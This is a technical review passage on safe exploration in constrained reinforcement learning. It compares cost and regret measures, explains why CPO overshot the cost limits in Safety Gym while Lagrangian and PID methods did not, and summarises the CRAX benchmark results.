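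Ray and colleagues also rank any agent whose final policy fails to meet the cost limit below every agent whose final policy meets it. If two agents meet the limit after equally long training, one ranks higher if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure. Cost rate therefore only matters among agents whose final policies meet the limit, which is a surprisingly low priority for safety during training in a safe exploration benchmark. For example, an agent that trains with a low cost rate but finishes with a cost of 27 ranks below one that trains with a high cost rate and finishes with 24.

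### Whether safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

Theorists have a more precise version of the disagreement between cost rate and excess cost. They study regret, the total by which a learner falls short over its whole training, and constraint-violation regret is the part that concerns the cost limit. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two versions. For a single constraint, with π<sub>k</sub> as the policy in episode *k*, they are

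$$\text{Reg} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big) \qquad\qquad \text{Reg}_+ = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d,\; 0\big)$$

The plain sum counts an episode below the limit as a negative number, which offsets violations in other episodes, whereas Reg<sub>+</sub> counts it as zero. If the costs in the earlier table are the policies' expected costs, the plain sum is 0 for all three runs, while Reg<sub>+</sub> is 0 for the steady run, 1,250 for the alternating run and 2,250 for the run with the bad start.

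Cost rate corresponds to the plain sum, Reg. Reg equals *K*(ρ<sub>c</sub>*L* − *d*), apart from the difference between observed and expected costs, so Ray and colleagues' condition for a compliant training run amounts to requiring Reg ≤ 0. Average excess is Reg<sub>+</sub> divided by *Kd*. An upper bound on Reg<sub>+</sub> is also an upper bound on Reg, but a run can have a Reg of zero and still violate the limit in half of its episodes.

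The theorems mostly bound how fast regret can grow. If it grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, running 100 times as many episodes raises the bound on total violation only 10 times, and the bound on average violation per episode falls to a tenth. Efroni and colleagues proved such a bound on Reg<sub>+</sub> for algorithms that use linear programming to solve a full planning problem before every episode. For Lagrangian algorithms, which need much less computation and are the basis of most practical methods, they could prove it only for the sum with cancellation. They left open whether a stronger bound was possible.

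The obstacle was the same oscillation that Stooke and colleagues saw in Safety Gym. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that the oscillation keeps the individual policies from even approximately meeting the limits. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out that an algorithm could have zero regret with cancellation while being unsafe in every second episode, as happens in run B. They compare this to crashing a vehicle into a wall and then making up for it by driving too carefully in the next episode.

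Müller and colleagues damped the oscillation with two extra terms, one that rewards the policy for staying random and one that discourages large penalty weights. This gave the first efficient Lagrangian-type algorithm whose Reg<sub>+</sub> provably grows more slowly than the number of episodes. In their small simulations, the versions without these terms did not achieve this, so cancellation also occurs when the algorithms are run.

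The guarantee is very weak, though. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) lists its growth rate as *K*<sup>0.93</sup>, so halving the bound on the average violation takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a square-root rate. The paper's own algorithm does much better by adding a safety margin. It starts with a stricter limit, when it has little data about the environment, and relaxes that limit as it collects more. The total violation then stays nearly constant however long training lasts, but the shortfall in reward can grow as fast as *K*<sup>5/6</sup>.

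Recent papers still use the distinction. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) defines both versions and notes that the one without cancellation stops an agent from offsetting large early violations by playing safe later, as happens in run C. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (October 2026) has to modify its main algorithm to obtain a guarantee for what it calls hard violation.

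It is unclear how much of this carries over to Safety Gym, because Efroni, Müller, Zuo and their colleagues all assume a finite number of states and actions, whereas a Safety Gym robot has continuous sensor readings and a neural network policy. Even Reg<sub>+</sub> allows some cancellation, because it uses each policy's expected cost. The policy that drives through the wet concrete in a random half of its episodes has an expected cost of 25, so its Reg<sub>+</sub> is zero, but its record of accidents would look much like run B's.

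### Safe on average, unsafe in half the states

Cancellation can also happen between situations. A policy may cost nothing when the hazards are spread out and 50 when they surround the goal, and still average 25. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, argue that this is unacceptable for real safety-critical tasks, and propose a limit for each state separately:

$$v_C^{\pi}(s) \le d \quad \text{for every feasible starting state } s$$

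Here *v*<sub>C</sub>(*s*) is the expected future cost from state *s*, with later steps discounted. A state is feasible if at least one policy could meet the limit from that state. The definition needs an exception for infeasible states because no policy can avoid a violation from them. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead and the car can only brake, no policy prevents the crash.

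Ma and colleagues tested the difference on two Safety Gym tasks, with a limit of 10% unsafe steps instead of the usual 2.5%. During training, they sampled batches of states and estimated the future cost from each. Under TRPO-Lagrangian, the estimates were spread roughly symmetrically around the limit. The average estimate met the constraint, but about half of the sampled states violated it.

When unsafe shortcuts earn reward, a good optimiser raises the average cost to the limit. If costs are spread symmetrically around that average, half of the states will exceed the limit even when the algorithm is working correctly.

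The finished policies showed the same pattern. On the Car robot's goal task, PPO-Lagrangian averaged 9.8% unsafe steps, just within the limit, but 47 of 100 test episodes exceeded it. Ma and colleagues' own algorithm, which learns a separate penalty weight for each state, exceeded the limit in only 8 of 100 episodes. However, it also averaged fewer unsafe steps, at 6.1%, and its return was 7.5, compared with 11.0 for PPO-Lagrangian. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more cautious behavior overall, and a fairer test would give PPO-Lagrangian a limit of about 6%.

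### How long a violation lasts

All the measures so far would be unchanged if someone shuffled the steps within each episode. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker object to this in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, and propose the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. Let *D* be the group of episodes that an algorithm collects between updates, *m*<sub>τ</sub> the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps in episode τ, and *l*<sub>τ</sub> the length of that episode. Then

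$$\text{MCC}_D = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau} \qquad\qquad \text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{MCC}_D\big]$$

Suppose a robot takes 50 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. The episodic cost is 50 however those steps are spaced. The episode's value is 50/1,000, or 0.05, if the unsafe steps are all consecutive, but only 1/1,000, or 0.001, if there are safe steps between each of them.

In their published EMCC results, Eckel and colleagues split training into thirds so that low values late in training don't obscure high values early on. Within each third, they take the highest value from every group of episodes and average the top 10% of those values. The published figures therefore describe the worst moments in each third of training.

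They give two reasons for caring about long violations. The first is that a long violation does more harm than a few brief ones. The second is that an agent that briefly crosses the edge of a forbidden area learns where the edge is, while an agent deep inside learns little. This second reason is about efficient learning, which doesn't necessarily go with reducing harm.

Eckel and colleagues compared five algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and on Circle2D, a small environment of their own, with three seeds each. In Circle2D, the agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden circle, and the best safe route leads around to a corridor on the far side. Episodes last at most 50 steps and the cost limit is 5. Three of the algorithms build on SAC (soft actor-critic), which stores and reuses past experience. One of these, WCSAC, limits the average cost of the worst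 half of episodes instead of all episodes.

The table shows three cases in which EMCC and cost rate disagree. The final cost is the average over test episodes after training, and the limit is 25 in the two Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

| Task | Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC, last third of training | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D, level 3 | CPO | 0.11 | 0.20 | 8.3 |
| Circle2D, level 3 | WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
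| PointCircle1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.58 | 74.7 |
| PointCircle1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.21 | 182.4 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 0.01 | 0.19 | 42.6 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.06 | 0.10 | 57.1 |

In Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, but late in training WCSAC's worst unsafe stretches lasted half an episode, while CPO's lasted a fifth of an episode. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely, even though its final policy broke the limit and WCSAC's did not. In PointCircle1, SAC-Lagrangian was unsafe almost twice as often as TRPO-Lagrangian, but its unsafe stretches were much shorter.

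The EMCC values for PointCircle1 and PointGoal1 are hard to compare because EMCC uses the highest value in each group of episodes collected between updates, and the groups differ in size. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO collected 10 or 20 episodes per group, while the SAC algorithms collected one. Suppose two algorithms behave identically, and each episode has a 2% chance of containing a long stretch worth 0.8 and otherwise has a value of 0.1. The top 10% of groups would average 0.24 with one episode per group but 0.8 with 20, because a third of the larger groups would contain a long stretch. Differences of that size could account for the gaps in both tasks. The Circle2D result is more convincing because CPO had the lower value there even though the grouping tends to raise it.

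An unsafe agent can also have a low EMCC. At level 2 of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC of the five algorithms in the last two thirds of training, at 0.18. Its final policy had a cost of 9, and 9 steps out of 50 is 0.18. The agent had learned to always take the shortest route, straight through the forbidden area. Eckel and colleagues recognise this and recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

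Dividing by episode length helps more clearly when episodes can end early. In a task with a hopping robot, TRPO-Lagrangian had lower episodic costs than another SAC algorithm in the first third of training, but mainly because its episodes were much shorter. Its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76. That gap isn't large for three seeds, but it reverses the ranking from the cost curve. The division can also overcorrect. A robot that breaks the speed limit for all 20 steps before it falls scores 1, while one that breaks it for 500 of 1,000 steps scores at most 0.5.

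### Training actions or test episodes

Every measure also depends on which episodes it includes. Ray and colleagues recommend counting all of the agent's experience during training, rather than only its behaviour in separate tests. Such tests cover only a few of the policies the agent passes through, and researchers often run them with the policy's randomness switched off, which removes part of how the agent explores.

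Safety during training can differ greatly from the safety of the finished policy. At level 2 of Circle2D, the finished policies of one SAC algorithm had a cost of zero over 100 test episodes. In the last third of training, the same algorithm's EMCC was 0.57, so its worst training episodes still contained unsafe stretches longer than half the episode. Ma and colleagues' counts of dangerous episodes also come from tests of finished policies, so they measure safety after learning.

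CRAX uses both training and evaluation episodes. The scores in its main comparison come from 128 evaluation episodes with the final policy. The source of CumViol is less clear, because Tomilin and colleagues refer to the "evaluated" episodic cost but also say that they computed the measure from the training curves. Their list of experimental settings says that reported costs come from training rollouts, so CumViol almost certainly counts violations during learning. The distinction would matter less outside a simulator, where a robot could hit someone during either training or evaluation and a full count would include both.

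### Which measure suits which harm

Total cost and cost rate suit minor harm that adds up evenly, like scratches on a warehouse floor. Total cost is better for estimating the damage a training run would do, because extra safe episodes don't lower it. Cost rate is more useful for comparing runs of somewhat different lengths.

Excess cost suits harm that begins above some tolerance. Zuo and colleagues give the example of a power grid, where violations build up mechanical or thermal stress, and a later day of low load doesn't remove the stress from an earlier overload. They also cite automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may cause irreversible harm. A cost of 0 or 1 per step is too crude for these cases, whatever formula is used. For accidents that must never happen, a simple count of failures is hard to improve on.

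EMCC suits harm that grows with unbroken exposure, such as a motor overheating. It is a poor measure for Safety Gym's vases, since 50 separate contacts might break 50 vases while one contact of 50 steps might break only one. Any average is suspect when the harm falls on particular people, because a car's excellent record on empty roads does not protect a pedestrian at a difficult junction. A limit for each state, or at least a count of violating episodes, is more appropriate in such cases.

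Researchers don't have to choose one measure in advance. Anyone can calculate all of these, except the per-state costs, from the original list of zeros and ones and the points where episodes and updates begin. For a run of 10 million steps, the list takes up about 1.25 megabytes.

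## What the first Safety Gym comparison found

In 2019, Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms on Safety Gym: PPO, TRPO, the Lagrangian versions of both, and CPO. To their surprise, CPO finished above the cost limit in nearly every environment, although it was designed to stay close to the limit at every update. The much simpler Lagrangian methods roughly met the limit. This difference needs explaining because CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian are both based on TRPO.

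Each of the five algorithms ran on all 18 constrained environments with three seeds, for a total of 270 runs. Runs lasted 10 million steps with the Point and Car robots and 100 million with Doggo, or about 10.8 billion simulated steps in total. The policies were feedforward networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, so each action depended only on the current observation. The three constrained algorithms had a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. Point and Car agents collected 30,000 steps between updates, which gave about 333 updates per run, and Doggo agents collected 60,000. Ray and colleagues chose settings such as learning rates by hand for each class of algorithm.

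### High returns or low costs

The table gives the averages over all 18 environments, relative to unconstrained PPO. Violation is the amount by which the final policy's cost exceeded the limit.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

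Suppose PPO ends with a cost of 75 in some environment, 50 above the limit of 25. A violation of 0.593 would then mean a final cost of about 55, and a violation of 0.018 would mean about 26. A policy whose cost fluctuates slightly around 25 also gets a small positive score, so the small scores of the Lagrangian methods don't necessarily mean they failed.

CPO kept most of PPO's return while cutting the cost rate by about a third. The Lagrangian methods cut the cost rate by about three quarters but lost at least two thirds of the return. CPO clearly ranks below them under Ray and colleagues' rule because its final policies exceed the cost limit. But these results don't establish that CPO is worse at trading return against cost. Testing that would require comparing the methods at equal cost, for example by giving TRPO-Lagrangian a higher limit, and the 2019 experiment used only one limit.

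The averages also hide large differences between robots:

| Algorithm | Point: return | Point: violation | Car: return | Car: violation | Doggo: return | Doggo: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.436 | 0.975 | 1.158 | 0.909 | 0.688 | 1.513 |
| CPO | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.794 | 0.361 | 0.552 | 1.065 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 | 0.014 | 0.374 | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.348 | 0.054 | 0.373 | 0.004 | 0.0 | 0.021 |

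PPO-Lagrangian learned nothing useful on Doggo, where its return was 0.0. Unconstrained PPO and TRPO both learned to walk with Doggo, and the Lagrangian methods earned reasonable returns with Point and Car, so the difficulty is in learning to walk and avoid hazards at the same time. This may be because the penalty takes effect before the robot can steer, when the easiest way to lower the cost is to move less. PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate on Doggo was still 0.218, about a fifth of PPO's, even though it didn't learn the task.

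CPO's violation on Doggo was 1.065, slightly worse than PPO's, although PPO ignores costs. TRPO, which scored 1.513, is a fairer comparison because CPO is built on it. CPO's violation was about 30% lower than TRPO's on Doggo and at least 60% lower on the other two robots. The constraint therefore had some effect on all three robots, but far too little. Doggo accounts for 60% of CPO's overall violation score, but without Doggo the score would still be 0.357, more than ten times that of either Lagrangian method.

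The Lagrangian methods earned much lower returns at level 2, which has more obstacles than level 1. TRPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 0.509 to 0.153, and PPO-Lagrangian's from 0.354 to 0.126. CPO's return fell from 0.946 to 0.621. Its violation score also fell, from 0.757 to 0.428, but CPO didn't necessarily take fewer unsafe steps, because the score is relative to PPO's cost, which was much higher at level 2.

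Results look better on the recommended smaller set of six environments. CPO's return there was 1.021 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.565, compared with 0.784 and 0.331 on the full set. Only one of the six uses Doggo, so a researcher who tests on the small set will mostly miss the walking problem.

### One CPO update

At each update, CPO uses the latest batch of experience to estimate four quantities. The first, *c*, is the current policy's cost minus the limit. The vectors *g* and *b* describe how the return and the cost would change with a small change in each of the network's weights. The matrix *H* describes how strongly changes in the weights alter the policy's choice of actions. CPO then looks for the change in weights, Δ, that solves

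$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^{\top}\Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^{\top}\Delta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta \le \delta$$

This treats return and cost as linear, which is reasonable for small steps. The first constraint keeps the predicted cost after the step within the limit. The second keeps the new policy close to the old one, and δ sets how close. Without the first constraint, this would be an ordinary TRPO step.

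If the cost is so far below the limit that no permitted step could reach it, the cost constraint makes no difference and CPO takes the TRPO step. If the cost is so far above the limit that no permitted step could bring it back, CPO ignores the reward and takes a recovery step that only lowers the predicted cost. In all other cases the solution has the form

$$\Delta = \eta\, H^{-1}(g - \lambda b)$$

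where η is a step size and λ is a penalty weight on cost. CPO calculates both from the current batch and discards them afterwards. Finally, it shortens the step if necessary until the estimated cost meets the constraint. This check uses the batch that the old policy collected, so the new policy's real cost only becomes known when the robot acts on it.

Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far an idealised version of this update can overshoot the limit:

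$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

γ is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight. ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from taking one action from the new policy instead of the old one. With the paper's own settings, γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the permitted overshoot is about 5,600ε. An agent that was unsafe at every step would have a discounted cost of 200, so the bound rules nothing out once ε is above about 0.035. A real step can do much better than the worst case, but the theorem alone guarantees little.

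### One Lagrangian update

The Lagrangian baseline in the 2017 CPO paper moves the weights in the same direction, *H*<sup>−1</sup>(*g* − λ*b*), and differs mainly in where λ comes from. It keeps λ from one update to the next and adjusts it by

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

where α is a learning rate. If the measured cost is 35 and the limit is 25, λ rises by 10α. If the cost is still 35 after the next update, λ rises by 10α again, and it keeps rising until the cost comes down. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts λ in the same general way but uses PPO's method of updating the policy.

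Control engineers call this integral control, because λ is in effect a running total of past violations. Achiam (2021) notes in his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that this total is needed to eliminate violations that would otherwise remain once training has settled. CPO has no equivalent to this running total.

### How each responds to a persistent error

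Suppose both algorithms start with a policy whose cost is 35 unsafe steps per episode, and both always underestimate the next policy's cost by 10. CPO measures the current cost correctly and picks a step predicted to lower it to 25. Because the prediction is 10 too low, the new policy's cost is still 35. The next update starts from the same violation and repeats the same error, so the cost stays at 35 again.

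For the Lagrangian method, suppose a penalty weight of λ would produce a policy with a cost of 45 − 20λ if the estimates were right. A weight of 1 would then meet the limit exactly. The error adds 10, so the real cost is 55 − 20λ, or 35 at a weight of 1. With α = 0.02, the two algorithms proceed as follows.

| Policy | CPO: predicted cost | CPO: actual cost | Lagrangian: λ | Lagrangian: actual cost |
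|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 35 | 1.00 | 35.0 |
| 2 | 25 | 35 | 1.20 | 31.0 |
| 3 | 25 | 35 | 1.32 | 28.6 |
| 4 | 25 | 35 | 1.39 | 27.2 |
| 5 | 25 | 35 | 1.44 | 26.3 |
| 10 | 25 | 35 | 1.49 | 25.1 |

The Lagrangian method's estimates are as wrong at the end of training as at the beginning, but a weight of 1.5 compensates for the error. This correction depends on measuring the cost of real episodes accurately, which is easy in a simulator. If the sensor that records accidents missed some, the Lagrangian method would settle at the wrong cost too.

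The error matters this much only because it is persistent. If CPO's predictions were too low as often as they were too high, its cost would scatter around 25 instead of staying at 35. Adding a safety margin by lowering the limit from 25 to 15 would make CPO settle at exactly 25 in this example, but choosing the right margin requires knowing the size of the error.

The Lagrangian method has its own weakness, its dependence on α. At α = 0.001, the cost would still be above 33 after ten updates. At α = 0.1, the weight would alternate forever between 1 and 2, and the cost between 35 and 15. The example assumes that the policy adapts fully to each new weight. A real policy takes time to adapt, which makes oscillation more likely.

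### An inference, not a measurement

Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failure to approximation errors, but their experiment did not isolate those errors. Achiam explains the reasoning more carefully in his thesis. CPO constrains an approximation of the cost, and the results indicated that this approximation was within the limit. The real cost exceeded the limit, so he and his co-authors "surmise" that the approximation was wrong. This inference is sensible, but it doesn't identify which part of the approximation failed. They could have tested this by giving CPO much larger batches, or by replacing its learned cost estimates with accurate ones, and checking whether the violations disappeared.

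One possible explanation is CPO's straight-line approximation of the cost function. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the approximation matches the true cost's value and slope at the current policy but can become inaccurate as the policy changes. *CUP* (2022) adds that no theory describes the gap between CPO's simplified problem and the original one. The type of cost may also matter. According to *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), CPO's method assumes a cost that varies continuously, whereas Safety Gym's cost jumps between 0 and 1.

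The estimate of *b* can also be wrong. Achiam reports in his thesis that one setting made this estimate much too large on the more complex robots of the 2017 experiments and led CPO to take unsafe steps. This makes sense when the cost is above the limit, because overestimating the slope makes a small correction look sufficient.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured one of these errors directly by comparing the future costs that an agent's network predicted with the true values, obtained by averaging over 1,000 episodes. The predictions were consistently too low during training. The researchers attribute this to the learner favouring actions whose noisy cost estimates are lowest. If two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12, the lower of the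 two estimates averages 9.

This supports the idea of a persistent error, but Gao and colleagues found the same underestimation in a Lagrangian method with a more responsive penalty weight, so underestimation can't fully explain the difference between CPO and the Lagrangian methods. Their finding is consistent with both having faulty estimates and only the Lagrangian methods gradually compensating. It doesn't prove this, partly because CPO relies on differences between predicted costs, and an error that was the same in every state would cancel out.

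Later papers have sometimes treated the inference as established. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) reports that CPO broke the limit in all four tasks of its comparison "due to approximation errors", citing Ray and colleagues for the explanation. The violations are new evidence that CPO tends to miss its limit, but the paper repeats the original inference about why.

### The conflict with the 2017 result

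Achiam and colleagues had found the opposite in 2017, when they compared CPO with the Lagrangian baseline on five combinations of robot and task, using five or ten seeds. The robots either ran in a circle inside a safe zone or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO held the cost close to the limit, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or overcorrected. In one case, the Lagrangian method's cost was acceptable until the four-legged robot learned to run, about 350 updates into training, and then jumped because the penalty weight could not rise fast enough.

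Ray and colleagues acknowledge the contradiction and conclude that Safety Gym is harder than the environments researchers had previously used to test CPO. Achiam was a lead author of both papers, so bias against CPO is an unlikely explanation. But the two experiments differed in several ways besides difficulty.

The most important difference is probably that the 2019 version left out a safety margin. The 2017 version of CPO used a small neural network to estimate the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. It added this probability to the cost and constrained the total, so the real cost had to stay below the limit by some margin. The network also turned abrupt costs of 0 or 1 into a signal that rose as danger approached. Four of the five tasks used it, and for those tasks the published comparison with the Lagrangian method plotted the cost with the probability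 added, not the real cost.

Achiam and colleagues also ran CPO without the predictor on the two tasks with the four-legged robot. The predictor almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, but CPO came close to meeting the limit even without it. Leaving it out is therefore unlikely to explain violations as large as those in Safety Gym, unless the predictor matters more there, which Ray and colleagues didn't test.

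CPO also had more data per update in 2017, with between 50 and more than 3,000 episodes (batch size divided by episode length), compared with 30 for Point and Car in Safety Gym. The 2017 tasks had much simpler surroundings, with no dense field of hazards. The Lagrangian baseline may also have been at a disadvantage in 2017, because Achiam and colleagues tried only two learning rates for its penalty weight, 0.001 and 0.01, and reported the better one. Any of these differences could have contributed to the reversal.

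TRPO-Lagrangian also limits the size of policy updates, so CPO's failure in 2019 isn't evidence against such limits in general. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) keeps TRPO's approach but changes how the distance between policies is measured, so that every policy within the permitted distance is safe according to the estimated cost. The paper reports smaller violations than common safe algorithms produce, with competitive returns.

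### What three seeds and hand tuning can support

Three seeds per environment are very few. If two algorithms were equally good, all three runs of one would beat all three runs of the other about one time in ten. Across 18 environments, this would happen once or twice by chance, so the ranking in any one environment is weak evidence.

The gap in violations between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is much more reliable, because it is based on 54 runs per algorithm and appears for all three robots at both levels. The difference between the two Lagrangian methods, 0.018 against 0.026, is too small to be meaningful. TRPO-Lagrangian's higher return, 0.331 against 0.24, comes mostly from the Point robot, where plain TRPO also beat plain PPO by 44%. It probably reflects the base learner more than how the algorithm handles the constraint.

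A poorly tuned setting affects every run that uses it, so averaging over more seeds would not have removed its effect. Ray and colleagues warn that their hand-tuned results don't represent the best that each class of algorithm can do. In his thesis, Achiam describes a similar problem in research on exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states. A series of new methods had each appeared to improve on the last, but much of the improvement disappeared when other researchers compared them under more equal conditions.

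The 2019 experiment shows that Lagrangian methods can roughly meet a cost limit in Safety Gym with ordinary effort, since one working configuration is enough to prove it. CPO did not meet the limit when run without its failure predictor and with the settings Ray and colleagues chose, but the experiment doesn't rule out that another version would have.

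## What later comparisons found about related algorithms

The 2019 comparison could not separate the effect of a constraint method from that of the learner it was attached to. Tomilin and colleagues came closer with CRAX, because most of their algorithms are versions of PPO. They trained plain PPO and seven algorithms that account for costs on eight tasks at three levels, with 500 million steps per run and ten seeds. No algorithm was best everywhere. P3O was best most often, but it also violated the constraints most during training among the four algorithms with a published training record.

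### How the algorithms use the cost

PPO estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average, and makes actions with a high advantage more likely. It stops adjusting an action's probability once that probability has changed by more than a set fraction, called the clip range. Most of the constrained versions keep this procedure but change what counts as a good action.

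PPOCost subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 1. PPO-Lagrangian replaces the reward advantage *A*<sub>r</sub> with *A*<sub>r</sub> − λ*A*<sub>c</sub>, where *A*<sub>c</sub> is the cost advantage and λ adapts during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation".

PPOPID changes only how λ adapts, using the damped update of Stooke and colleagues. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, three terms that engineers combine in thermostats and autopilots. A simplified version of the derivation shows why the extra terms help. Let *e* be the cost minus the limit. Each update moves the policy only slightly, so suppose that λ controls how fast the cost changes. Above some value λ\* the cost falls, and below it the cost rises:

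$$\dot e = -b\,(\lambda - \lambda^*)$$

The plain Lagrangian method raises λ in proportion to the violation, so λ̇ = α*e*. Combining the two equations gives

$$\ddot e = -\alpha b\, e$$

This equation describes a weight on a frictionless spring, so the cost swings around the limit forever. λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. The proportional term adds β*e* to λ, which changes the equation to

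$$\ddot e = -\alpha b\, e - \beta b\, \dot e$$

The new term opposes the cost's movement in either direction, as friction does, so the swings die out. The derivative term responds to how fast the cost is rising, which lets λ increase before the cost reaches the limit. Stooke and colleagues warn that the derivative term can cause instability. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends the idea with a controller that also estimates outside disturbances, and shows that the plain and PID updates have the form of special cases of this controller.

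The other four algorithms depart further from PPO-Lagrangian:

- PPOSauté adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's observation and penalises the agent once it has spent the budget.
- P3O penalises only the part of the estimated cost above the limit. In CRAX, the penalty weight starts at 0.01, grows by 10% at a time while the agent violates the constraint and shrinks by 10% at a time otherwise.
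- FOCOPS first calculates the best constrained update as a set of action probabilities, then trains the network to match them. It has no clip range.
- CRPO has no penalty weight. It takes a step that improves reward when the estimated cost is within the limit, and a step that lowers cost when it isn't.

### Wins and safe finishes

Tomilin and colleagues call a result safe if the final policy's cost is below 25, and count the safe algorithm with the highest reward as the winner. With eight tasks at three levels each, an algorithm could win up to 24 times. The last two columns of the table use a looser limit of 27 with the same published costs.

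| Algorithm | Wins | Safe | Wins, limit 27 | Safe, limit 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 7 | 88% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 6 | 96% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 5 | 88% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 1 | 100% |
| PPO | 2 | 12% | 2 | 12% |
| PPOPID | 1 | 79% | 1 | 100% |
| PPOCost | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 25% | 1 | 25% |

The gap between PPOPID's 79% and PPO-Lagrangian's 96% overstates their difference, because none of PPOPID's five failures had a cost above 26.5. CRPO missed two wins by even smaller margins. At level 3 of the Reach task it had the highest reward of any constrained algorithm but a cost of 25.0, and at level 3 of Circle its cost was 25.3. The large failures of PPOSauté and PPOCost are more informative. Both often finished with several times the permitted cost, and the looser limit doesn't help either of them.

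Some of the wins also mean little. P3O won level 3 of Lift with a reward of 0.1, while the other safe algorithms scored 0.0. Plain PPO won twice because the best way to earn reward on those tasks happened to stay within the limit.

A high safety percentage doesn't show that an algorithm learned the task. FOCOPS was safe at every level of Humanoid Velocity, but at level 1 its reward was only 228, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian had the same problem at level 3 of Point Goal, where it was safe with a reward of 7, while P3O was safe with a reward of 56.

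On level 2 of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned a reward of 73.3 and stayed within the limit, while plain PPO earned 30.0. PPO ignores costs, so it could have learned the same policy as FOCOPS. Its lower reward must come from how it learned, which suggests that the base learner or its settings also lowered the rewards of some PPO-based algorithms.

### What happened on the way

Tomilin and colleagues also published level 1 training records for PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS. They measured how quickly each algorithm learned by dividing its average reward over training by the best final reward on the task. P3O had the highest mean score, 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPOPID. But P3O also had the worst CumViol, the average excess cost as a fraction of the limit, on every task except Point Circle and the two tasks where no algorithm exceeded the limit.

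On Humanoid Velocity, P3O, PPO-Lagrangian and PPOPID all finished well within the limit, with costs between 12 and 19, but all three had exceeded it during training. P3O's average overshoot was larger than the limit itself. This could reflect a long period of moderate violations or a short period of severe ones. Plain PPO finished with a cost of 1,153 on this task, and just over 2% of training at that level would produce an average overshoot equal to the limit. FOCOPS never exceeded the limit, but it barely learned to run.

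During training, PPOPID violated the constraints less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the limit, as the spring equation predicts. Its final scores were slightly worse, but the training record is more relevant to safe exploration.

There is no record of training violations for CRPO, PPOCost or PPOSauté, or for any algorithm at levels 2 and 3. P3O and FOCOPS won mostly at those levels, so their training violations are unknown for most of their wins.

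### How much a ranking depends on seeds

Tomilin and colleagues ran 20 seeds of every algorithm on all eight level 1 tasks to find out how many seeds a reliable comparison needs. They calculated the half-width of the 95% confidence interval, the "plus or minus" part of a result, as a percentage of the mean. It averaged about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Seeds beyond five helped much less. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but still about 30% on Push, Lift and Pathway.

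A margin of error of ±40% would hide most of the differences that researchers report between related algorithms. In CRAX's own training curves, three seeds were too few to rank the algorithms clearly. A narrow interval can also be misleading. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports a related problem on a simulated racing task, where repeated runs with identical settings sometimes diverged substantially.

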